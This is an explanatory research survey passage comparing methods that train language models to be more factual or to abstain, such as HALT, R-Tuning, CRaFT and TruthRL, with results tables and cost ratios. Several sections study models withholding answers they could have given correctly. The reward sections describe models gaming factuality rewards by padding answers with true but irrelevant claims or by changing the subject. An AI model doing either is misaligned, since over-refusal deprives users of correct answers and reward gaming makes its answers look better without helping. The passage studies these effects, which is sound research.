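Unlike preference training on a fixed set of answers, reinforcement learning has to score new answers throughout training, and the original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut this to under five seconds by running the checks in parallel. Their reward is

S / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + S) + μ × R

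where R is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weights of the last two. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

The relevance term is there because a model can score well on the other two terms by changing the subject. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes is answered that he is an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

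The 1 in the denominator of the precision term slightly favours detail. A single correct claim earns 0.5, while nine correct claims earn 0.9. Adding a claim raises the term's expected value if the claim's chance of being right exceeds S / (T + 1), which is slightly below the answer's current precision. A claim with a 55% chance of being right therefore raises the expected value in an answer that is half right but lowers it in one that is 90% right.

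Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write out its reasoning before answering. They used 3,000 synthetic questions for SFT and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over six long-answer tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
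|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT on the most precise of ten samples | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then preference training | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reward for precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

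The model with the highest precision also gave many more supported claims than the original, yet it had the lowest win rate. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found that it padded its answers with general statements that were true but irrelevant. Precision and claim counts can therefore both improve while the answers get worse. Adding the relevance term to the precision reward lowered precision by only 1.6 points and raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) guards against padding with a length penalty and a separate reward for general quality.

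The main published model gives weight to precision and relevance but none to detail. Its unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer, while its supported claims rose by 23%, so on these measures precision improved without reducing completeness. Even on biographies, which depend heavily on recall, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1% and supported claims from 10.3 to 14.8. However, no person checked the claims, and the tests did not include mathematics, coding or other general skills.

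### No reward if anything is wrong

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) use a much simpler reward in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. A checking model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with passages from web pages that the researchers collected in advance. The reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. They call this the binary retrieval-augmented reward.

If the claims in an answer are independent, the expected reward is the product of their chances of being right. Adding a claim with a 50% chance halves the expected reward, while adding one with a 99% chance lowers it by only 1%. The reward therefore strongly favors removing the weakest claims. But adding a claim never raises the expected reward, and "I don't know" receives the full point. Only a separate penalty for drifting away from the original model (the KL penalty) keeps the answers informative. When Chen,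 Asai and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, 0.001 led to overly short answers and 0.003 prevented this. But the main Qwen3-8B run used 0.001 without this problem, so the safe value probably depends on the model.

These are the results for Qwen3-8B. The first column of figures shows the average share of wrong claims across two long-answer tests. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies on general requests. The last column shows the average score on ten tests, including AlpacaEval, that cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

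| Training | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval | Ten general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT on the most factual samples | 60.9% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| Preference training | 53.4% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing reward | 37.5% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

On biographies, training with the all-or-nothing reward cut the number of claims per answer from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, while wrong claims fell from about 21 to 5. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have left about four correct ones, so the model was highly selective about which claims it dropped.

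The VeriScore baseline seems to have had no relevance term, which weakens the comparison, because Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had also found that answers got worse without one. General skills changed little partly because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of the ten tests fell by more than 10%. Still, the average score did not fall, and the largest drop on any test was two points, in instruction following.

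A stricter version of the reward did reduce completeness. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, gave an answer no reward if any of its sentences was contradicted or unsupported. For each question, they measured completeness against a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. About half of their training questions came with a source document. The table shows Qwen3-4B's results.

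| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| All or nothing | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combination | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |

The combined reward gives a weight of 0.5 to full support, 0.4 to the checklist and 0.1 to a judge's preference, so an answer with one unsupported sentence can still earn something for its content. This kept the answers complete, but most of the gain in accuracy disappeared on Qwen3-4B. The combined reward worked better on the second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, where it raised the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 36.4% to 46.1%. With the all-or-nothing reward, full support reached 51.2% but coverage fell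 to 16.3%.

The better coverage is partly expected, because training and testing both use checklists made in the same way. The creative-writing results don't have this problem, and they suggest that a strict factuality reward can make a model less helpful on tasks that involve few facts. Wang and colleagues also found that almost every biography written from memory contained unsupported claims, whichever reward they used. Their evidence is therefore more about faithfulness to a supplied document than about factual recall.

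### Removing or marking the parts a model gets wrong

HALT needs only SFT. The pretrained model answers each training question, and a program splits the answer into fragments, such as single facts, steps of a calculation or lines of code. A larger model, Llama3-405B, checks each fragment against a reference. The facts in a biography are independent, so the program deletes the wrong ones. In a calculation, later steps depend on earlier ones, so the program replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". The model then trains on the edited answers. On hand-labelled samples, the checker misjudged about 0.3 of 10 facts per biography and 1.1 of 8 lines of code.

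The developer can adjust the model's caution by sampling several answers to each question and choosing a better or worse one to edit. If the model only occasionally gets a step right, that step will be missing from a poor sample, and the trained model will learn to stop before it. Each level of caution needs its own trained model. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) instead puts the desired share of correct facts in the prompt and trains one model to follow it, using examples covering 500 subjects.

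Franzmeyer and colleagues trained a cautious Llama3-70B on biographies, mathematics, medical questions and coding together. On average, 87% of the fragments in its answers were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. But its answers contained only 25% of the correct fragments that a full answer needs, about 53% of what ordinary fine-tuning achieved. Wrong content fell by more, roughly nine-tenths if these averages are taken at face value.

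Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained separate models for each subject. The table gives F1 scores for Llama3-70B, measured against a full answer.

| Training | Biographies | Mathematics | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Same, with a random number of final fragments cut | 0.12 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| Abstaining from whole answers | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 |
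| HALT | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.41 |

HALT clearly beat whole-answer abstention, especially in coding. Its combined score was considerably higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning only for biographies. In the other subjects, the two methods' scores differed by at most 0.03, so HALT's gain in correctness roughly equalled its loss of completeness. For medical answers, randomly cutting off the end did just as well as HALT, presumably because the model already got most fragments right.

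Excluding ties, a less cautious HALT model won 50.8% of comparisons with the original Llama3-70B. It won 66% on biographies but only 42% to 45% on the other three subjects. The prompts all came from the four test sets, so the result is weak evidence about general skills. It also doesn't cover the more cautious model, which reached 87% correctness.

Marking doubtful fragments avoids most of the loss of completeness. In a HALT variant for mathematics, medicine and coding, the model labels everything from the first likely error onward as "Uncertain" but still writes it out. Correctness among the unmarked fragments improved about as much as with ordinary HALT, and the full answers, including marked fragments, were about as complete as after ordinary fine-tuning. A programmer can still use and repair doubtful code.

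Luo, Peng and colleagues put reliability labels in the model's reasoning, which the user need not read. They rated each reasoning step with VeriScore and labelled it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the answers to rely on the reliable steps. In 1,000 examples, the rewriting raised average precision from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the new answers added nothing that wasn't in the original reasoning or answer. Training on the labelled reasoning and rewritten answers together raised average F1 across five tests by 2.6 to 10.3 points, depending on the model.

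### Results when other teams repeat the training

Luo, Peng and colleagues also trained their models with both kinds of reinforcement learning reward. The table shows average F1 on the same five tests.

| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | All-or-nothing reward | Labelled reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 | 69.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 | 73.1 |
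| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 |

Both rewards helped Llama considerably but barely helped the two smaller Qwen models. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Chen, Asai and colleagues, who used the same two Qwen models. A model that drops most of its wrong claims and keeps its right ones should have a clearly higher F1, but in this test Qwen3-8B's F1 on biographies rose only from 39.9 to 40.1 with the all-or-nothing reward. Either the repeated training was less effective, or the published gain depends on how the researchers extracted and checked the claims.

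Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five factuality methods, including FLAME and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. None improved substantially on the original model. On biographies, FLAME reduced the number of claims per answer from 27.6 to 23.5, but precision did not improve (35.1% before, 33.8% after).

Amatya and colleagues gave Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' method a weak test, running only 400 training steps (11% of the published number) and training a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general factual questions, while the number of supported claims fell slightly. They warn that the method rewards true but irrelevant claims, and found such claims in 36% of the trained model's biographies. That rate was at the low end of the range for the models that wrote long answers, so the training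 did not visibly make padding more common.

The repeated training did reduce accuracy on short answers, from 41.6% to 23.1% on TruthfulQA. Almost all of this drop occurred during the SFT stage, before any factuality reward. The SFT examples had taught the model a long-answer format that suited these questions badly.

Amatya and colleagues also tested the published model from FactAlign, a 2024 method that labels both whole answers and single sentences as desirable or undesirable. On 190 questions, its precision was 73.0%, compared with 67.5% for the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It made 12.0 unsupported claims per answer instead of 14.7, and 32.4 supported ones instead of 30.5. But when they used the method to train the smaller gemma-2b without the general-purpose data FactAlign had included, F1@100 fell from 0.428 to 0.401.

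## How many correct answers does the added caution cost?

A model that abstains more often gives fewer wrong answers, but some of the answers it withholds would have been right. Dividing the right answers lost by the wrong answers removed gives the cost ratio:

cost = (C before − C after) / (W before − W after)

In the worked example above, training removed 30 wrong answers and lost 4 right ones, a cost of about 0.13.

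Withholding answers at random removes right and wrong ones in the proportion in which the model gives them, so the ratio of right answers lost to wrong answers removed is C/W, or 0.8 in the example. A method with a higher ratio does worse than random withholding. If a wrong answer does λ times as much harm as a right one does good, training is worthwhile when the ratio is below λ, so a ratio of 2 is acceptable only if λ is greater than 2. The ratio is negative if right answers increase while wrong ones fall, and it has no useful meaning if wrong answers don't fall.

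### Answering from memory on CRAG

Wei and colleagues tested TruthRL's three-way reward on CRAG with and without retrieved web pages. For their R-Tuning baseline, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" only if all 256 were wrong. The abstention rates and losses of correct answers below are computed from their published figures.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Cost against the untrained model |
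|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 30.6% | 48.1% | 21.3% | – |
| SFT on reference answers | 24.3% | 75.7% | 0% | wrong answers rose |
| R-Tuning | 14.5% | 21.9% | 63.6% | 0.61 |
| Two-way reward | 35.3% | 64.5% | 0.2% | wrong answers rose |
| Three-way reward | 24.9% | 8.7% | 66.4% | 0.14 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1% | 44.5% | 15.4% | – |
| SFT on reference answers | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0% | wrong answers rose |
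| R-Tuning | 25.8% | 39.5% | 34.7% | 2.9 |
| Two-way reward | 42.8% | 57.2% | 0% | wrong answers rose |
| Three-way reward | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% | 0.05 |

Withholding the untrained models' answers at random would remove 0.64 correct answers for every wrong one on Qwen and 0.90 on Llama. R-Tuning therefore did about as well as random withholding on Qwen and much worse on Llama, where selective risk rose from 53% to 60%. On both models, the three-way reward lost far fewer correct answers for every wrong one it removed. On Llama, it reduced wrong answers by 28 percentage points and correct answers by only 1.4.

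Most of the difference between R-Tuning and the three-way reward seems to come from how SFT and reinforcement learning affect accuracy in general, with or without abstention, rather than from how well each teaches a model which answers to withhold. The table shows that when training included no abstention, SFT on reference answers lowered Llama's accuracy from 40.1% to 28.9%, while the two-way reward raised it to 42.8%. Compared with ordinary SFT, R-Tuning loses 0.18 correct answers per wrong answer avoided on Qwen and 0.10 on Llama. The three-way reward loses almost the same compared with the two-way reward, 0.19 and 0.10. It is still more selective than R-Tuning relative to chance, because the two-way model had more correct answers to lose. Withholding answers at random would have lost 0.75 correct answers per wrong answer avoided for the two-way Llama model and 0.41 for the SFT one.

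The choice of comparison also matters when the model can read retrieved pages. The model trained with the three-way reward gave more right answers than the untrained Llama model. Compared with the model trained for correctness alone, it gave 3.7 points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones, or 0.18 right answers lost for each wrong answer removed. The second comparison is more relevant to a developer who would have trained for correctness anyway.

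The cost ratio includes no penalty for abstentions themselves, but a user who gets no answer has still wasted a question. Wei and colleagues also rescored their models, deducting half a point for each abstention. With retrieval, the three-way Llama model scored 25.2, compared with 1.5 for the untrained one. The two-way model, which they left out of this test, would score 20.7. It would outscore the three-way model only if an abstention were more than about 0.7 times as bad as a wrong answer.

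### Rewarding abstention more or less

Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with three values of *a*, the reward for abstaining, and tested it on CRAG with retrieval. A right answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so answering had the higher expected reward when the chance of being right exceeded (1 + *a*)/2.

| Reward for abstaining | Break-even chance of being right | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
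|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

As the model becomes more cautious, it loses more correct answers for each wrong answer it avoids. Raising the reward for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 points of wrong answers and 1.1 points of correct ones, or 0.15 correct answers lost per wrong answer removed. Raising it again to +0.5 removed only another 3.6 points of wrong answers and 6.1 points of correct ones, or 1.7 correct answers lost per wrong answer removed. This is what one would expect if the model withholds its worst answers first. About 63% of the additional answers withheld in the last step would have been correct, which lies between the break-even points of 50% and 75%.

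Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 gives the best balance, which is true on the score they use, right answers minus wrong answers. If each error instead subtracts three points, the three models score −23.0, −1.6 and 3.1, and the most cautious model is the best.

Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, ran a similar sweep on two smaller models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B. They used MedMCQA, a set of four-option questions from medical entrance exams, and added "I Don't Know" as a fifth option. Each cell shows right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

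| Reward for abstaining | Break-even | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the fifth option | – | 44.8 / 48.6 / 6.6% | 65.4 / 27.3 / 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0% | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0% | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0% | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100% | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0% |

The break-even points explain much of this pattern. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time and earns −0.5 on average, so a model never gains by abstaining when the reward for it is −0.5. At a reward of +0.3, a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 65%. Granite is right about half the time, so if it can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, it earns more by abstaining on every question. Before training, with no option to abstain, Qwen was right 67.5%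 of the time, just above that threshold. A reward that suits one model can therefore make another abstain so often that it is useless.

The evidence is weaker than Jha and colleagues suggest when they conclude that moderate abstention rewards reduce wrong answers without severely harming accuracy. With an abstention reward of +0.3, Qwen gave 17.4 percentage points fewer right answers and 17.0 points fewer wrong ones than the untrained model, losing about one right answer for each wrong answer removed. With a reward of 0, it lost 9.7 points of right answers and gave almost as many wrong ones as before. Some of the loss is unrelated to abstention, because accuracy also fell after training with a reward of −0.5, where the model never abstained. The test sets contained only about 100 questions, so each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points.

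On open-ended mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone did not teach Granite to abstain. The untrained model had almost never said "I don't know", so there was nothing for the reward to reinforce. Jha and colleagues then added a round of SFT before the reinforcement learning, with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions. The final model got 35% right and 26% wrong. Compared with the untrained model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong, it lost 0.39 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided, which is reasonable. But reinforcement learning without the SFT round had reached 66% right and 34% wrong, and compared with that model, the final model lost almost 4 correct answers for each wrong answer it avoided.

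Using R-Tuning's rule to choose the "I don't know" questions gave even worse results on this test. The resulting model got 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. It made as many errors as the model that never abstained but gave a third as many right answers. Jha and colleagues think the SFT round caused the poor result, because it left the model abstaining on about 60% of questions and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

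### Why models abstain on questions they can answer

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) trace over-abstention after SFT to two faults in the training data.

The fault they call static conflict arises when similar questions get opposite labels. They compared the hidden states of questions in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and counted the "I don't know" examples that had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with an answered one. The count was substantial in several combinations of model and dataset. A model that learns to abstain on one question and answer a very similar one can't easily separate the two, so it may abstain on both. An and colleagues found the same overlap in the gray zone around their probe's boundary.

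Dynamic conflict arises because the model changes during training while the labels stay fixed. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered correctly with high certainty, so the training added little new knowledge. On MMLU, the probability of the right answer still rose for 63% to 69% of the questions that had started below 50%. Those questions would be labeled "I don't know" even though the model was getting better at them. These percentages include questions that improved only slightly. On TriviaQA, the share that improved was much lower, between 12% and 23%, so dynamic conflict may matter mainly for multiple-choice tests, where the model partly learns how to pick an option.

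Their remedy, CRaFT, changes which questions enter the training set.

1. It measures the model's correctness and certainty on every question. For TriviaQA, correctness is the share of ten sampled answers that match the reference, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to each other.
2. It fine-tunes a copy of the model as described above and measures correctness again.
3. It drops the unknown questions on which correctness held steady or rose.
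4. Of the known questions, it keeps those with the highest certainty. Of the remaining unknown ones, it keeps those with the lowest certainty and gives them "I don't know" as the target.
5. It trains the original model on this set, with four abstentions for every answered question.

The fourth step removes most of the questions that the model gets wrong with great confidence, so the training data contains few examples of abstaining on them.

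Zhu and colleagues compared CRaFT with sorting by correctness alone, as in R-Tuning. The figures are the shares of right and wrong answers on test questions from the training datasets, and losses of correct answers are relative to the untrained model.

| Test and model | Untrained | Sorted by correctness | Cost | CRaFT | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, LLaMA-2-7B | 45.6 / 52.8% | 44.5 / 39.6% | 0.08 | 43.9 / 36.4% | 0.10 |
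| MMLU, LLaMA-3-8B | 66.8 / 33.1% | 63.9 / 21.6% | 0.25 | 53.3 / 9.6% | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-2-7B | 54.0 / 46.0% | 41.3 / 18.3% | 0.46 | 38.5 / 12.9% | 0.47 |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3-8B | 66.8 / 33.2% | 45.4 / 13.2% | 1.07 | 43.5 / 10.9% | 1.04 |

CRaFT gave fewer right answers than the simpler method in all four rows and in three of four tests on other datasets, even though it was meant to reduce over-abstention. It removed more wrong answers than the simpler method, but usually lost a similar or higher number of right answers for each wrong one removed.

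Zhu and colleagues nevertheless report a clear improvement, because they use a score of their own, the Truthful Helpfulness Score. In the notation used here, it equals

C after − W after × (C before / W before)

so random withholding scores zero. It can also be written as the number of wrong answers removed, multiplied by the gap between the cost of random withholding and the method's own cost. A method can therefore raise its score by becoming more selective or simply by removing more wrong answers at any cost below chance. On MMLU with LLaMA-3-8B, CRaFT raised the score from 20.4 to 34.0 by removing twice as many wrong answers, although each cost more than twice as much.

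The score's penalty for an error also depends on the model's initial accuracy. For LLaMA-3-8B on either dataset, a wrong answer counts about twice as much as a right one. With equal weights, CRaFT's lead on MMLU shrinks to 1.4 points, and on TriviaQA the model scores slightly lower after training with either method than it did before. The large share of "I don't know" examples probably contributes to these losses, since An and colleagues found that this share strongly affects how often a model answers.

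### When the retrieved documents don't help

Many assistants search for documents before answering, and the search sometimes returns nothing relevant. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don’t Know?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues tested whether a model then answers from what it learned in training. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B factual questions in Chinese with no documents, with ten irrelevant documents, or with one helpful document and nine irrelevant ones.

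A question counted as known if the model could answer it reliably without documents. Before R-Tuning, the model abstained on none of its known questions when given no documents, and on 35.5% of them when given ten irrelevant ones. After R-Tuning, the over-abstention rate with ten irrelevant documents was 67.8%.

Zhou and colleagues also trained the model with irrelevant documents in the prompt, teaching it to give the reference answer if it knew it and to refuse otherwise. This lowered the over-abstention rate to 27.0%. Another version added examples with one helpful document, which the model was trained to always answer. The published rates imply these shares of all questions, given as right, wrong and abstained.

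| Training | No documents | Ten irrelevant | One helpful, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 / 57 / 3% | 11 / 53 / 36% | 86 / 14 / 0% |
| R-Tuning | 32 / 49 / 19% | 8 / 20 / 72% | 79 / 14 / 7% |
| With irrelevant documents | 40 / 49 / 10% | 33 / 24 / 42% | 64 / 13 / 23% |
| Mixed | 41 / 58 / 2% | 41 / 53 / 6% | 83 / 17 / 0% |

The table shows that with irrelevant documents, R-Tuning mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions, at a cost of about 0.07, despite its high over-abstention rate. The untrained model already got half of the known questions wrong in this condition because the documents misled it, and both models answered only about 14% of them correctly. The larger loss of correct answers occurred before the training, when the irrelevant documents reduced them from 40% to 11% of all questions.

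Training with irrelevant documents recovered much of that loss and more than halved the wrong answers. But when one document did contain the answer, the trained model's rate of right answers was 22 points lower than the untrained model's, and its rate of wrong answers was only about one point lower. It had learned to answer from memory and abstain if that failed, even when the answer was in a document. The mixed version avoided this problem, but it almost never abstained.

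Zhou and colleagues got a better balance with irrelevant documents by adding a step after training that compares the model's uncertainty with and without the documents. The result determines whether the model uses the documents, answers from memory or abstains. Combined with the training on irrelevant documents, this step lowered over-abstention from 27.0% to 17.6%, and wrong answers to known questions from 15.8% to 5.9%. They tuned the thresholds on separate questions, and the published comparison covers only the condition with no helpful document.

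Abstaining when the retrieved documents are unhelpful is sometimes correct. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 models on questions about Minecraft features that appeared on the game's wiki after the retrieval corpus had been collected. Retrieving related but insufficient pages significantly increased correct abstention in 38 of 40 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The same reaction to missing evidence loses correct answers when the model could have answered from memory.

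### Instruction following and user preference

Training a model to abstain could also make it worse at tasks unrelated to missing knowledge, though the limited evidence on instruction following is reassuring. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) describes training that rewards models for answering when a supplied text is sufficient and abstaining when it isn't. The trained models generally matched or beat the originals on IFEval, a standard test of instruction following. Abstention depended heavily on the mix of training examples. Training only on questions that called for abstention caused severe over-abstention, and training only on answerable ones caused the reverse.

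Ordinary instruction tuning, which doesn't target abstention, can also make a model abstain too much. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compares pretrained Gemma models with their instruction-tuned versions on FLD, a test of logical deduction. In the smaller models, each point of accuracy gained came with 0.8 to 1.5 points of false abstention. This side effect largely disappeared in the models with 26 and 31 billion parameters.

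Users may dislike abstention even when it spares them an error. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 AI responses to general-knowledge questions. Depending on the group, the system declined to answer never, occasionally or often, with or without an explanation. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers and least satisfied when the system declined. Invented answers ranked in between, although participants rated them as less accurate than the correct ones.

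Explaining why the system declined, for example because it lacked relevant information, raised satisfaction when it declined occasionally but not when it declined often. Participants rated its remaining answers as no more accurate than those of a system that always answered, so declining did not increase their trust. Training on ratings like these will favour guessing over abstention.

However, satisfaction is a poor guide to what helps people, and these participants had no stake in the answers. An earlier experiment, *Know What Not To Know* (2023), measured performance instead. Its 108 participants labeled sentences about jackets and laptops with help from a program that suggested labels. They chose the correct label significantly less often when the program suggested the wrong one than when it abstained.

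## Do the gains hold on questions unlike the training data?

Most of the test questions so far came from the same datasets as the training questions, but users also ask questions unlike any in those datasets. A model might learn to say "I don't know" to questions about minor architects without learning anything general about the limits of its knowledge. Out-of-distribution tests check for this by using a dataset, task or reason to abstain that was absent from the training data. The gains are generally less reliable the more the test differs from the training data, and they depend heavily on the training method.

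### Other factual questions

Wei and colleagues trained TruthRL only on CRAG but also tested it on Natural Questions and on HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two datasets whose questions take several steps to answer. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without retrieved pages. Each cell gives right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The abstention rates and selective risks are computed from the published figures.

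| Test set | Untrained | R-Tuning | Three-way reward | Selective risk, untrained and three-way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRAG (training dataset) | 40.1 / 44.5 / 15.4% | 25.8 / 39.5 / 34.7% | 38.7 / 16.3 / 45.0% | 53%, 30% |
| Natural Questions | 43.9 / 49.2 / 6.9% | 25.9 / 42.5 / 31.6% | 43.8 / 30.9 / 25.3% | 53%, 41% |
| HotpotQA | 34.0 / 53.9 / 12.1% | 23.2 / 26.7 / 50.1% | 33.2 / 18.9 / 47.9% | 61%, 36% |
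| MuSiQue | 10.5 / 64.7 / 24.8% | 4.5 / 25.2 / 70.3% | 8.2 / 16.0 / 75.8% | 86%, 66% |

The gains from the three-way reward carry over well. Wrong answers fell by 18 points on Natural Questions and 35 on HotpotQA, while right answers fell by less than a point on each. Transfer was weakest on Natural Questions, where selective risk fell half as much as on CRAG, although the untrained model was equally unreliable on both.

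The model also still answered some questions when it should have abstained. On MuSiQue, two thirds of the answers it gave were wrong, and its right-minus-wrong score was −7.7, below the 0 it would have scored by always abstaining. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also scored slightly below zero on Natural Questions (−1.6) and MuSiQue (−1.7). Under the training reward, answering was better than abstaining only when the chance of being right was above 50%, but on unfamiliar questions both models often answered when their chance was lower.

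With retrieved pages, Llama's right answers increased on all three unfamiliar datasets. On HotpotQA they rose from 44.6% to 52.3%, while wrong answers fell from 49.0% to 14.9%. Compared with the model trained with the two-way reward, the three-way model lost 0.18 right answers for each wrong answer removed on CRAG, the training dataset, 0.19 on MuSiQue, 0.37 on Natural Questions and 0.48 on HotpotQA. Withholding answers at random would have lost about 1.5 right answers for each wrong one on Natural Questions and 1.7 on HotpotQA, so the model's abstentions on those two datasets were still selective, though less so than on CRAG.

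The R-Tuning baseline was much less stable. Without retrieved pages, its wrong-answer rate on Natural Questions fell by only 7 points, while its right-answer rate fell by 18. With retrieved pages, it abstained on 18.5% of CRAG questions but only 2.9% of those in Natural Questions; its wrong-answer rate on Natural Questions was 47.5%, compared with 50.7% before training.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced R-Tuning, had reached a more favourable conclusion. They describe refusal as a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on one task and use on another. To test this, they trained on 15 of ParaRel's 31 kinds of fact and about half of MMLU's subjects, and held back the rest. The table shows results for the replacement version on the held-back questions, with shares computed from the published answer rates and accuracies.

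| Held-back questions and model | Untrained: right | Ordinary fine-tuning: right | R-Tuning, replacement: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, 3B | 30% | 39% | 18% / 23% / 59% |
| ParaRel, 7B | 34% | 43% | 20% / 9% / 72% |
| ParaRel, 13B | 34% | 42% | 23% / 7% / 70% |
| MMLU, 3B | 25% | 24% | 1% / 2% / 98% |
| MMLU, 7B | 31% | 39% | 7% / 6% / 87% |
| MMLU, 13B | 48% | 51% | 33% / 16% / 52% |

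After fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B abstained unnecessarily more often on unfamiliar kinds of fact than on familiar ones. Among ParaRel questions it had answered correctly before fine-tuning, it abstained on about 40% of those about unfamiliar kinds of fact, compared with 17% for familiar kinds. On MMLU, the rate was no higher for new subjects (37%) than for familiar ones (43%), perhaps because all the questions share the same four-option format.

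The 13B R-Tuning model nevertheless did better than the ordinarily fine-tuned one on the held-back ParaRel questions, with a right-minus-wrong score of 16 against −16. The two had tied on familiar questions. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 25 points on familiar kinds of fact but by only 7 on new ones, so a model that always answered was wrong on most of the held-back questions. Abstaining helps more when the model knows less, even if the model is less accurate at choosing which questions to decline.

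A method that improves results on the training dataset can also make them worse elsewhere. The extra training round that let the model choose between the right answer and an abstention gave LLaMA-13B more right answers on familiar facts, with almost no downside. On unfamiliar facts, it produced 34% right and 22% wrong answers, a difference of 12 points, compared with 16 for the simpler method.

The padding version, which always gives an answer, had higher average precision on held-back questions than ordinary fine-tuning in four of six comparisons and lower in two. Its largest lead was 13 points, for LLaMA-13B on ParaRel, where ordinary fine-tuning scored 14 points lower than it did with the 7B model. After training on a mixture of five datasets, R-Tuning also led by 1.0 to 4.6 points on HaluEval, which was not in the mixture. But HaluEval's questions come with a supporting passage, much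 like those from HotpotQA, one of the five training datasets.

### Mathematics after training on facts

Wei and colleagues took models trained on CRAG and tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that require several steps of arithmetic instead of a recalled fact.

| Training on CRAG | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| SFT on reference answers | 16.3% | 83.7% | 0% |
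| R-Tuning | 2.4% | 6.4% | 91.3% |
| SFT on the model's own reasoning | 79.5% | 19.6% | 0.9% |
| Three-way reward | 84.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% |

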